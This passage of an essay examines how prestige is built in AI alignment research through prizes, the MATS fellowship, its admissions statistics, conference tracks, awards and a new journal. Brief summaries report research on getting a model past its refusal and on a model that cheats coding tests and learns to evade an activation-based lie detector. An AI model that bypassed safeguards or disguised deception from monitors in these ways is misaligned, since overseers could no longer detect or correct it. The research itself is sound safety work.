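AI also makes some kinds of contest harder to run, because models can already write plausible research proposals quickly, though OscarD expects advanced AI to help judge entries. If ARC repeated its contest now, it would probably receive far more than 197 entries, and judges would learn much less about a person from a good one. An honour for a body of work would be less affected, because a jury can consider how someone chose problems and led a project over several years.

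### The honours that exist

The Corrigibility Research Fund, which began in 2026, awards prizes that are closer to an honour than those of the earlier contests. In *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), its manager, Max Harms of MIRI, promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes that year. Researchers don't apply for the prizes. Harms looks for good work that is already published, and one stated reason for the prizes is to honour that work publicly.

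On 30 September, Harms (2026) announced in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* that about two dozen researchers would share $75,000, including $27,000 that the fund had paid out in July. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that allow people to change them later. Harms deliberately passed over some of the most important thinkers on the subject, including Christiano and Soares, to reward people who hadn't yet "made it". This directs the money to people who need it more, but forgoes the prestige a new prize can gain by going to people who are already widely admired. Harms acknowledges that the choice of winners reflects one person's opinion. Harms hopes to make the prizes regular, predictable and large, so that researchers aim for them year after year.

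Researchers wanted funding before they did the work. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1*, more than 100 people applied for the fund's first grants, requesting a total of about $2.5 million, and eight received a total of $132,000.

No large, regular honour for alignment research seems to exist yet. The closest from a mainstream institution is an award for using AI to benefit humanity, given by AAAI, the main American AI society. In January 2025, AAAI gave Stuart Russell the award and $25,000 for his work on provably beneficial AI and his leadership in creating the field of AI safety (AAAI, 2025). This was an honour in the full sense, from the kind of society that capabilities researchers respect. But the award isn't specifically for alignment. In December 2025, AAAI announced that the next winner was Shakir Mohamed of Google DeepMind, for helping communities around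 the world learn about AI and shape how people use it (AAAI, 2025).

Capabilities researchers have better-funded contests to enter. The ARC Prize, which is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, rewards progress on puzzles that test how well AI systems handle unfamiliar problems. Its Paper Prize alone offers up to $450,000 in 2026, while the three alignment contests together paid out about $400,000 over more than five years.

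## The MATS fellowship and selective entry to the field

A selective fellowship can give people standing while they are still learning, whereas most prizes go to people who have already done good work. The best-known fellowship in alignment is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), a non-profit research programme in Berkeley and London. It began in late 2021 with a pilot for about five people who had taken an introductory course on AI safety. By September 2026, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, 631 researchers had taken part and produced more than 220 papers.

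Each fellow joins a stream, a small group led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. The mentors come from AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, from non-profits, and from government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. Over about 12 weeks, most fellows plan and carry out a research project with help from a mentor and a research manager, then present a poster on it. In summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and up to $12,000 of computing power, along with housing, meals and travel. For the cohort starting on 19 January 2027, it offers a $19,200 stipend and up to $24,000 of computing power.

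More than 80% of fellows then win an extension of 6 to 12 months, so a new fellow can usually expect at least nine months of support. In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three by adding a ten-week autumn programme.

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, said the median fellow was 27 in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. (MATS sponsors the podcast, and the host has donated to MATS.) He said about 20% of fellows had no bachelor's degree yet and 15% already had a PhD. MATS therefore mostly reaches people near the start of a research career, though Kidd said it was considering one- to two-year residencies for senior researchers.

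### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

Before summer 2026, each stream reviewed its own applicants. That summer MATS reviewed applications centrally for the first time, in three stages. In the first, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad research areas, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. In the second, a language model scored the remaining applications against a set of criteria. In the third, the people with the best scores applied to particular streams, where mentors reviewed them, often with an interview or a trial task, and ranked the ones they wanted. The numbers below come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

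| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Went further with at least one stream, for example to a trial task | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS also gives rounder figures of about 2,200 applicants, 600 in the last stage and 120 offers, an acceptance rate of about 5.5%. The 600 probably includes only applicants who chose experimental research, by far the most popular area, since 638 of them reached the last stage.

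The second stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage. For experimental research, research skills counted for 50% of an applicant's score, technical skills for 35% and soft skills for 15%. Within technical skills, machine learning engineering counted for 50%, software engineering for 30% and mathematics for 20%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the chosen streams, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring subject, and by 0.6 if it was in a distant one.

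This multiplier can reverse the ranking of two applicants. Suppose each score is out of ten and a physicist gets 9 for research, 5.6 for technical skills and 7 for soft skills. If her research counts as distant, the 9 becomes 5.4 and her total is 5.7. A machine learning student with weaker but directly relevant research might get 7, 6.8 and 7, for a total of 6.9. Without the multiplier, the physicist would have ranked higher, with 7.5. The discount may be sensible, given the pivot penalty, but it makes the program less useful for recruiting talented people from other sciences, which is one of the things MATS advertises.

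### How selectivity creates prestige

Employers find it hard to judge a young researcher who has published little. A place at MATS shows them that an experienced alignment researcher chose this person from many applicants. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS tries to provide "credibility" through its demanding selection process, a reference from a well-known mentor, and usually a paper. Being selected would help a fellow get hired even if the programme taught her nothing. The value of being selected can also grow over time, as in Merton's cumulative advantage, because successful alumni attract better applicants.

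MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. Kidd gave these figures in the discussion of his post *AI safety undervalues founders*, adding that the 2025 rate was about 7% among applicants who completed every stage. Transformer reports that applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

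The twentyfold figure is hard to reconcile with Kidd's estimate that applications grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, which makes about sixfold over three years. A twentyfold rise would need a factor of 2.7 a year. A very small starting number in 2022 might explain the difference. Even at the lower rate, applications have grown much faster than the number of people working in the field, which Kidd estimates is growing about 25% a year.

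A low acceptance rate is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because a programme can lower its rate without finding better people. In 2026, MATS shortened its application so that most people could finish it in an hour or two, and it has begun advertising on podcasts and at NeurIPS. Both changes should bring in more applicants, including many with little chance of getting in.

People also apply to several fellowships at once. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an account by an applicant to the autumn 2026 cohort, describes rejections from the Astra fellowship, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of nine MATS streams. If most strong applicants apply this widely, every fellowship can reject nearly everyone while most strong applicants still get in somewhere. The applicant also suspected that having a famous co-author on a mathematics paper had helped, which would be a small example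 of the Matthew effect.

### Whether MATS picks the best researchers

The best evidence on this is an unsigned, 31-part admissions analysis from May 2026, which MATS (2026) appears to have produced for its own use. It draws on MATS's application records and mentors' evaluations of fellows, and it includes first-person recommendations for the next round of admissions, so the writer almost certainly worked for MATS or with it. A remark about saving a problem "to project memory" suggests that an AI coding agent did some of the work. Someone trying to improve admissions has little reason to flatter them, and no outsider has data this good. But some of the written conclusions don't match the analysis's own numbers.

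MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the sixth to tenth cohorts. For three of them, MATS had both applicants' scores on a standard coding test and mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The analysis first checks whether the test predicted admission. A randomly chosen applicant who got in had a higher coding score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% if the scores had been unrelated to admission.

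The test did not predict how mentors rated fellows. The correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Their average across the 198 fellows was about −0.09, with a margin of error of roughly 0.14. So among people who got in, mentors probably did not rate the better programmers much higher.

Mentors rated only people who had got in, so the results don't show that the test was useless. Someone who got a place with a poor coding score usually had something else to offer, such as an excellent research record. Better programmers could therefore make better researchers among applicants as a whole but show no advantage among the fellows. The results are a good reason to stop using the test to choose between strong applicants, but a weaker reason to stop using it to screen out poor ones. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. MATS still gave some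 applicants for the winter 2027 cohort a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, though this may be a different test.

Other information in the applications predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding score with education, experience and, for the two later cohorts, reviewers' scores for qualities such as independence and motivation. Together these explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts. The written summary puts the share below 25%, which is true of only one cohort. But each cohort had only 55 to 67 fellows with complete data, and in groups that small even irrelevant information will seem to explain some of the variation. If there were about eight pieces of information, a standard correction would lower the 34% to about 25% and the 26% to about 14%, so about a quarter is a reasonable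 upper estimate.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure. Mentors scored fellows separately on subject knowledge, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission, but the four scores mostly rose and fell together, perhaps because mentors formed one general impression and scored everything to match it. A generous mentor could also give the same fellow higher scores than a harsh one would, and no application form could predict that difference.

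Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth cohort to the ninth. This doesn't fit well with Kidd's claim, in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, that mentors' ratings and other measures of technical ability had consistently increased. He could still be right about ability, because mentors may raise their standards as fellows improve.

Applications were a better guide to who would publish afterwards. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used a statistical model to score fellows. When a fellow who went on to publish was paired with one who didn't, the first had the higher score 72% to 78% of the time. These figures are probably too high, since MATS built and tested the model on the same fellows. The most useful information was reviewers' assessment of an applicant's existing publications, so selection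 partly passes on earlier advantages, such as having had a good supervisor.

MATS seems able to recognise applicants who are unlikely to succeed, but not to rank the strong ones. Fine ranking within the top fifth is "largely guesswork", according to the analysis. An employer can reasonably take a place at MATS as a sign that someone is good, but it is only weak evidence that they are better than the 63 people on the summer 2026 waiting list.

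### What happened to the alumni

When MATS advertised its autumn 2026 programme, it reported that 80% of people who had finished before 2025 were working in AI safety or security, including independent researchers living on grants, and that 10% of alumni had co-founded active safety start-ups. By late 2026 the share working in the field had fallen to 75%, but this figure covered everyone who had finished before 2026. The drop may be entirely due to the newer fellows having had less time to find a job.

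MATS probably did make the difference in some cases. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London non-profit that works on alignment, says the organisation almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Founders need to know and trust each other, and the programme let Apollo's founders watch each other work before committing to anything. MATS publishes his comment to attract applicants, but unlike the percentages, it describes a specific way the programme mattered.

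In 2024, MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people (46%) responded. Of these, 49% worked or interned in alignment and another 29% did alignment research independently. Asked how MATS had helped them in job applications, 49% mentioned research or technical skills and 38% mentioned "legible career capital", meaning things on a CV that employers can easily recognise. Thirty percent said they would have taken part without a stipend, which suggests that the stipend was not what attracted them.

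A second survey in 2025 drew 123 replies. MATS counted 446 alumni a few months later, so perhaps three in ten answered. According to MATS's analysis, 32 people credited their outcomes to better research or technical skills, 30 to a stronger CV, 24 to professional connections and 21 to a mentor's reference. Skills came first, although according to the written summary, connections and the CV dominated and skills came up less often. Still, CVs, connections and references together received 75 mentions. This is some of the most direct evidence that recognition helps people start careers in alignment, but it shows only what alumni believe.

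Both surveys probably make MATS look better than it is. People with a good job in the field have more reason to answer, and the 2025 survey was open to anyone who chose to reply.

Even a complete count of alumni would not show how many people MATS added to the field. Applicants already want to work on AI safety, and MATS chooses those with the best prospects, so many would have entered the field without it. Suppose that 80% of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026, or about 101, end up in safety work. MATS added about 25 people if 60% of the 126 would have done so anyway, but only about six if 75% would have. Everything MATS has published about its alumni is compatible with either figure.

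### How to find out what MATS adds

To estimate the fellowship's effect, a researcher could use the waiting list to compare the last person each mentor accepted with the first person that mentor passed over, checking a few years later how many in each group work on alignment and how good their research is. The people judging the research should not know who had been a fellow. The design would resemble the Dutch grant study by Bol and colleagues.

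This comparison would need several cohorts. Even if all 126 people with offers accepted and none of the 63 on the waiting list got in later, a 15-point difference in the share doing safety work (say, 80% against 65%) would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Comparing only the closest cases would involve fewer people and be less precise. With three cohorts a year, though, MATS could have enough people within two or three years.

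Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff for the last stage of selection can't show what effect a MATS place has, even though the cutoff is based on a numerical score and has hundreds of people on either side. Mentors almost never ranked applicants who had only just passed it, so passing barely changed their chance of a place.

A lottery among applicants near the admission cutoff would be better still. If mentors can't reliably rank the strongest applicants, MATS would lose little by choosing at random, and it would learn whether the programme works by comparing those chosen with those not chosen. Many of those not chosen would go to other fellowships, so the comparison would measure MATS against the next best option, which is what a funder choosing between programmes needs to know.

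### Founders and field-builders

Kidd himself makes one of the main criticisms of the prestige that MATS helps to create. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argues that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organisations, run them or train others. Research jobs often also offer better pay and easier access to senior people, so people who would make good founders become researchers. He thinks this leaves too few organisations to employ the researchers that programmes like his produce. He calls the post "hot takes" and admits to a conflict of interest, since he runs the kind of organisation he wants people to admire more.

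If Kidd is right, prestige already draws people in, but it leads some of them into the wrong jobs. MATS responded in 2026 with a new track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field. The track may help, but it is too new to judge.

A commenter who had long assessed grant applications disagreed with much of the post. He thought that the best organisations in the field came from people who had worked out their own view of the problem, usually by writing a lot about it. He predicted that urging young people to found something would mostly produce companies that sell training material to the large AI labs. Kidd knew of two such start-ups, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety.

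### Work at AI companies

Another worry is that MATS trains people who then make AI systems more capable. MATS called this a real and important concern in 2023. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents worked on capabilities. Two people who answered late also did, which brings the total to three of 74, or 4%.

Those numbers depend on what counts as alignment. People on safety teams at the big AI companies generally described their work as alignment, but someone who thinks those teams mainly improve the companies' products would classify many of them differently. The 2025 survey doesn't settle this. According to its results, between 50% and 100% of respondents from each cohort worked at a leading AI company, and at least 83% from each worked at a safety organisation. Some people could belong to both categories, but the overlap is so large that there may be an error in the data.

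Kidd replies that the companies are growing two- to threefold each year regardless of what MATS does, and that it would be worse if the supply of safety researchers failed to keep up. This is a good argument if safety teams influence what their companies do. The commenter on his post doubted that they do, and thought that working at a leading lab had pushed many safety researchers to understate the risks.

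High salaries also make it hard to attribute the growth in applications to prestige. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the leading companies pay their safety staff as much as anyone else, and that a junior software engineer there might earn about $350,000 a year. He guessed that many mid-level safety staff earn over $1 million. Someone who didn't care about being admired by alignment researchers could still find MATS an excellent route to such a job.

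### People who want the credential

MATS advises people to reconsider applying if they mainly want "an academic credential or resume signal". This probably deters few of them, since alumni mention a stronger CV almost as often as better skills.

The commenter on Kidd's post thought the problem was already serious. He argued that as more people want to enter a field, more of them work out what the selectors are looking for and learn to display it. He believed the typical fellow had got worse over several cohorts, and said that by the end of a programme half the fellows couldn't really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd answered, also without data, that this didn't match his experience and that mentors increasingly wanted people who could run machine learning experiments.

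In MATS's ratings, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks from mentors for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14 in the three cohorts. The selection process may have created this pattern, because a mediocre programmer probably needed unusual commitment to get in. Even so, the ratings provide a little evidence that a programme can't count on getting more motivated fellows by selecting harder for technical skill.

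Even fellows with the best motives are under pressure to look productive. Kidd warned that someone who leaves MATS without a good paper or something similar may not get a job, because competition is so strong. Admission to the extension also depends partly on an anonymous review of each fellow's research plan and poster. A fellow with 12 weeks therefore has good reason to choose a subject that produces results quickly over a harder question that might produce none in that time.

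### Fellowships at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic, one of the companies that supply MATS with mentors, now runs a strong competitor, the Anthropic Fellows programme. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Fellows spend four months on safety research with the company's staff. They get about $15,000 a month for computing, compared with $24,000 for a whole MATS programme. More than 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of past fellows have joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety.

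Anthropic chose these fellows itself and watched them work for four months, so the fellowship is partly a long job interview. The hiring figure is good evidence that fellows impress the company, but like the figures for MATS alumni, it doesn't show how many would have gone into safety work anyway.

Kidd recalled that Anthropic's programme accepted about 2% of applicants, which he attributed to the company's famous name. If he remembers correctly, much of the appeal of the most selective safety fellowship comes from its association with a company best known for building highly capable models.

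A fellowship that admits more people tends to be less prestigious. SPAR accepted about 300 people in one recent round, roughly three times as many as MATS. It is remote, allows part-time work and pays no stipend. Kidd said he would bet that SPAR's participants have much less impact on average, though he acknowledged that a fair comparison would be difficult. OpenAI offered a fellowship for graduate students in 2023 and now has a safety fellowship as well. Smaller programmes include Astra, LASR and Pivotal.

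Anthropic has also extended its fellowship beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice to engineering students, lists separate tracks for AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Work on performance or reinforcement learning could easily make models more capable. A student can now gain the status of an Anthropic Fellow without choosing alignment.

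## Conference tracks, paper awards and a new journal

Conferences could do more than fellowships to give alignment researchers standing outside their own community. Almost anyone who hires machine learning researchers values a paper at a leading machine learning conference, while a fellowship mainly impresses people who already know the alignment field.

### What an acceptance is worth

Few hiring committees include an expert on every candidate's subject. Most members can't judge a paper about deceptive AI systems, but they know whether reviewers for ICML or NeurIPS approved it. A single acceptance is a substantial step for a student who needs about eight such papers to become a professor at a top university.

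An acceptance also lowers the risk of trying alignment research. If a student later decides to work on something else, an employer with no interest in alignment will still count the paper, but may never have heard of the forum where she posted her other ideas.

Getting a paper accepted can take several attempts, though. In the NeurIPS experiment where two committees reviewed the same papers, a paper that one committee accepted had a 43% chance of being accepted by the other. If each conference gives such a paper an independent 43% chance, 81% get in within three attempts, which take about a year. Someone on a 12-week fellowship may need the credit sooner.

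Acceptances have also become more common. The big AI conferences now receive more than 10,000 submissions each, according to a position paper that ICML honoured in 2025 (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!*, 2025). When a conference accepts thousands of papers, getting one in shows that a researcher is competent, but winning admiration takes something rarer, such as an award.

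### The alignment track at AAAI

AAAI holds a large annual conference on all areas of AI. Machine learning researchers usually rank it a little below NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, but it is a respectable place to publish. Its 2025 and 2026 conferences each had a special track for alignment. AAAI was unusually open, for a scientific society, about wanting to raise the subject's standing. In its 2026 call for papers, AAAI (2025) said it wanted to present alignment problems as research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research".

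The call covered eight topics, from interpretability and the control of superintelligent systems to governance and public participation. It gave reviewers four criteria:

- whether the paper addresses a problem central to making AI systems safe, secure and aligned with human values
- whether it engages with earlier alignment research
- whether it offers a new method, perspective or analysis
- whether the evaluation is good enough to show that the approach helps to achieve or understand alignment

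None of these requires a state-of-the-art score. The second should also discourage people from adding the word "alignment" to an unrelated paper, because they would have to read the field's literature first.

dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), an index of the conference's papers, lists 106 in the alignment track. They fill 979 pages, compared with 586 pages for the 2025 track in the proceedings that AAAI (2025) published. If papers were about equally long in both years, the 2025 track had a little over 60, so the track grew by roughly two-thirds in a year. It is still a small part of the conference. The last alignment paper ends on page 38,182 of the 2026 proceedings, and the track accounts for 2.6% of the pages up to that point.

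Some of the 106 papers would belong in any alignment track. Gabriel Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias as an obstacle to scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check. Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy examined the misalignment that can result from treating means as ends. Judging by their titles, other papers are much less closely related to alignment, such as a test of how well language models write Chinese essays, a paper on colour perception in AI systems, an attack on programs that predict stock prices, and a method for explaining melanoma diagnoses. Their authors may have made a good case for relevance, but someone reading "AAAI alignment track" on a CV can't assume that the work had much to do with controlling advanced AI.

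### Raising a subject or setting it apart

In a separate track, reviewers are more likely to know the earlier work, and a conceptual paper doesn't have to compete with one that tops a leaderboard. A student can also point to the track when a supervisor doubts that alignment is a proper research subject.

But AAAI does not transfer papers between the alignment track and the main one, so a paper submitted to the alignment track cannot be accepted to the main track that year. Readers who suspect, rightly or wrongly, that special tracks have lower standards may discount everything in them. This gives the most confident authors a reason to choose the main track, which would make the suspicion more accurate.

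AAAI's *AIA track oral talks 1* (2025) lists an hour of the track's own talks, on the oversight and governance of advanced AI, on the morning of 22 January 2026. A capabilities researcher could spend the whole week at the conference without hearing a talk on alignment, and so have no chance to come to admire the work.

ICLR's rapid rise is a less encouraging precedent than it might seem, because AlexNet had already given deep learning a good deal of prestige by the time the conference began. AAAI is attempting the harder task of using a venue to create prestige that alignment research doesn't yet have.

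The conference's awards suggest that alignment has not reached "the same level" there. AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2026 outstanding paper award winners* (2026) names five outstanding papers, on subjects such as robot vision, causal models and formal logic, but none from the alignment track. AAAI also honoured two papers from its other special track, AI for social impact, one on mapping plant traits from the public's photographs and one on finding slums in satellite images. It announced no equivalent award for alignment. Creating one might be one of the cheapest ways to raise the subject's standing, since Jin and colleagues found that prize money matters less than how recent the honoured work is.

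AAAI is at least continuing its alignment track. AAAI's *Journal Track* (2026), a call for the February 2027 conference in Montréal, lists an alignment track among that year's other calls for papers.

### Who wins the main awards

Awards at the leading machine learning conferences are better evidence of what the field admires, because the judges have no particular reason to favour alignment. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how that year's winners were chosen. The programme chairs used reviewers' scores and nominations to pick 53 candidates, including some from each of the conference's eight subject areas. They cut the list to 22, looking for excellent papers that might have lasting value and would interest people outside a small specialism. A committee of 11 researchers then read the papers without the authors' names. It could give as many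 awards as it liked, and gave two, plus five honourable mentions.

A paper counts as alignment research in the table if its main stated aim is to keep AI systems from deceiving people, escaping control or breaking the rules their developers trained into them. The table covers the highest award for ordinary papers and leaves out position papers, which argue for a view about the field.

| Conference | Top awards | Mainly about alignment |
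|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 3 | 1 |
| ICML 2025 | 6 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 4 | 0 |
| AAAI 2026 | 5 | 0 |
| ICML 2026 | 2 | 0 |

The winning ICLR paper found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer, so an attacker who moves the model past a refusal can often get the rest.

Alignment research won one of the 20 top awards, or 5%. By Silva's count, safety papers made up 6.4% of those accepted at ten conferences in 2025, so alignment research has won top awards roughly in proportion to its size. That is better than its old reputation would suggest, although one more winner would double its share of awards.

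The result also depends on the rule for what counts as alignment. CollabLLM, one of the 2025 ICML winners, trains chatbots to work out what a user wants over a whole conversation instead of answering each message in isolation. It reported 18.5% higher task performance on average, and 17.6% higher user satisfaction in a study with 201 participants. Like InstructGPT, the paper is about serving users' intentions, so a looser rule would count it as alignment. CollabLLM would also make a better product, so it is hard to say whether the committee was honouring alignment or capabilities.

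One of the five honourable mentions at ICML 2026 went to a paper that counts under either rule. In it, Mohammad Taufeeque, Stefan Heimersheim, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy studied what happens when developers train a model not to set off a lie detector. The detector was a simple program that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while it works). The model had to write code that passed a set of tests, and it could cheat by writing the expected answers into its code. Training against the detector might make the model honest, or it might teach it to cheat without getting caught.

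The researchers found that this happened in two ways. In some cases the model's activations changed so that the detector no longer recognised the deception. In others the model wrote text that got past the detector, typically by including an excuse for the cheating. The activations drifted during training even without a penalty for setting off the detector, and the team proved that the usual training methods don't directly push a model to disguise its activations. A strong penalty for setting off the detector helped when the researchers combined it with another that kept the model close to its original behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues called the problem important and the findings highly useful, but thought that words like "deception" and "honesty" could sound somewhat anthropomorphic. Some of the old discomfort with alignment's vocabulary therefore remains, but the committee still honoured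 the work.

Gleave also co-wrote a paper in AAAI's 2026 alignment track on attacking the safeguards around language models. The ICML paper will probably do more for his standing with capabilities researchers, because it beat papers on every other subject.

ICML also gives a test of time award to a paper from ten years earlier. The winners in 2025 and 2026 were capabilities papers, one on training neural networks in far fewer steps and one on reinforcement learning with many copies of an agent running in parallel. Hardly any alignment papers from 2015 or 2016 could have competed. NeurIPS has a similar award. The 2017 paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues on learning from human preferences appeared at NeurIPS and would be a strong candidate in 2027, though largely because it led to better products.

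### An award for a critic

Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won ICML's 2026 award for best position paper. Their title says that the alignment community is "unintentionally building a censor's toolkit". In the abstract, they argue that people can use alignment methods for harm as well as good, and they match current methods to possible misuses and to cases that have already occurred. They also argue that the closer researchers come to a perfectly aligned model, the better the tool they give to anyone who wants to control what people read. They consider this urgent because so many people now get information from AI and because politics in many places is becoming more authoritarian.

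With RLHF, for example, a company can tell raters to prefer refusals when users ask how to make nerve gas, and a government can tell them to prefer refusals when users ask about a massacre. The training code would be the same in both cases, and any improvement that made the first model harder to trick would do the same for the second.

This is a good argument against assuming that all alignment research is beneficial. It follows almost directly from defining alignment as getting a system to do what its designers or users intend, since some designers have bad intentions. It is a weaker argument for doing less alignment research, because governments can already censor AI systems with cruder filters, and highly capable systems that ignored their developers would be dangerous in other ways. Ball and Hackemann want researchers to plan for deliberate misuse and propose some safeguards, but they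 don't ask researchers to stop.

The award is a mixed sign for alignment's standing. If a conference's members considered a field irrelevant, they would have little reason to honour a critique of it. Critics used to say mostly that alignment research was pointless, but Ball and Hackemann object that it works too well. Agarwal and colleagues wrote that the paper challenges a comfortable belief among "some of us" that "we are a force for good", wording that counts alignment researchers as part of the machine learning community.

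However, the award went to critics of alignment research. One of ICML's two position paper awards in 2025 also went to a critique, in which Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty argued that AI safety researchers focus too narrowly on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophic risks and should prioritise the future of work. No alignment research won a top award for ordinary papers in either year.

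These awards shouldn't carry too much weight. Position papers are meant to challenge people, and the track's two chairs chose the 2026 winner from a list of nominations. They were looking for important but neglected issues, which favours critics of any popular subject.

### The Alignment Journal

Some alignment research fits poorly even at conferences with an alignment track. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed journal, is meant for the theoretical and conceptual part of this research. Its managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, think machine learning conferences overemphasize short-term capabilities, and that traditional journals are slow and seldom have editors or reviewers who know the alignment literature. Workshops are quicker, but workshop papers do little to advance a researcher's career.

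The editors want papers whose main claim would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. One of the first submissions, for example, is about when an owner can safely let a panel of AI systems approve another AI's actions, even though no member of the panel fully shares the owner's goals.

Suppose the owner cares about profit plus safety, one reviewer cares only about profit and the other only about safety. Each reviewer approves an action only if it doesn't reduce the quantity that reviewer cares about. If both approve, neither quantity falls, so the owner is no worse off, even though neither reviewer is aligned with the owner. The paper generalises this to a panel that may ignore up to *k* objections. This is safe exactly when, whichever *k* reviewers are removed, the owner's utility equals a non-negatively weighted sum of the remaining reviewers' utilities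 plus a term that is never negative. In the two-reviewer example, ignoring one objection would be unsafe because the profit-minded reviewer could approve a dangerous action alone.

Conference judges are willing to reward theory. One of the two top awards at ICML 2026 went to a mathematical result about diffusion models, the kind of system behind many image generators. The stronger argument for the journal is that conferences have too few reviewers who can judge this kind of alignment theory.

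The journal will reject some papers without review, including those that mainly offer a benchmark or dataset and those that judge a training technique mostly by its performance without explaining the principle behind it. It would probably have rejected the InstructGPT paper, even though Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, is one of its advisers. The journal leaves most work that counts as both alignment and capabilities to conferences and companies, which already reward it, and reserves its own recognition for research with less commercial value.

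### Paying and naming reviewers

Most academic reviewers work without pay or public credit. Riedel and MacKinlay regard reviewers' attention as the scarce resource in publishing and plan to offer both. One payment scheme they proposed starts at $100 plus $20 a page and doubles that for an excellent review. It adds $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a summary of the paper for readers. For a 20-page paper, an ordinary review delivered a week early would earn $600, and an excellent one delivered two weeks early with the summary would earn $1,500.

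The founders thought it would be reasonable to pay reviewers a total of about $3,000 per paper. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. Paying reviewers might cause arguments about whose review was excellent, and outsiders might see the journal as another way for researchers to collect charitable donations. Many foreign students and government employees, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, can't accept payment, though they could direct it to a charity.

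Reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper. If the journal accepts it, the journal plans to publish their names by default, and one of them writes the summary, originally called a "reviewer abstract". It explains what the paper contributes, what its weaknesses are and who should read it, which tells an outsider far more than acceptance alone. The founders tested the idea on papers from ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. Abram Demski, who won money in two of the earlier alignment contests, had a paper there about when a decision-making procedure would choose to keep itself unchanged. His reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, explained why the framework might be useful, but warned that the mathematics was dense, the assumptions were strong and the proofs might disappoint anyone hoping for surprising theorems.

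Riedel and MacKinlay say openly that they want writing, editing or reviewing for the journal to be "credibly status-accruing", so that it is a sensible use of time for someone building a career. They also expect to give awards to the best papers.

Like the AI Alignment Prize before it, the journal started with little prestige of its own, but it has gained more from the people associated with it. The eight senior editors include Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, who also chaired AAAI's 2026 alignment track. The advisers include Scott Aaronson, a well-known computer scientist, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI. The advisers don't normally handle papers, so they may help the journal mainly through their reputations. An unknown theorist might be more willing to submit a paper to a journal that a Fields medallist has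 endorsed.

A venue that needs prestige can become cautious about some of the work it was created to help, and this concern has already affected discussions about what the journal should publish. A reader who asked whether it would take speculative philosophy was told that even a slight impression of softness could hurt a new technical journal. The editors later included moral philosophy in its scope, and one of them, Seth Lazar, is a philosopher.

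The founders acknowledged a similar danger, warning that a badly run journal could become a "status-chasing bottleneck", make good alignment research harder to pick out or waste researchers' time. They promised to publish figures on its speed and authors' satisfaction, and to continue the journal only if alignment researchers find it useful.

It is too early to judge *The Alignment Journal*. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced there on 22 October that anyone could submit a paper. At that point the journal listed four papers under review and none published. It had filled three of the nine reviewer places for those papers, and two papers had no reviewer. The founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission, which will be difficult unless they find reviewers much faster.

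The founders of a new alignment journal could follow the example of *Quantum*, a physics journal that became respected within about ten years, although alignment researchers may not have that long.

### Publishing online first

Many safety researchers see little reason to wait for reviewers. AAAI asked for full papers by 1 August 2025, announced its final decisions on 8 November and held the conference in late January. An author who submitted on the deadline waited 14 weeks for a decision and almost six months to present the work. A post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a related site for more technical work, can get a reply from an expert the same day. If AI systems keep improving at their present speed, a finding about them may be out of date before it is presented at a conference.

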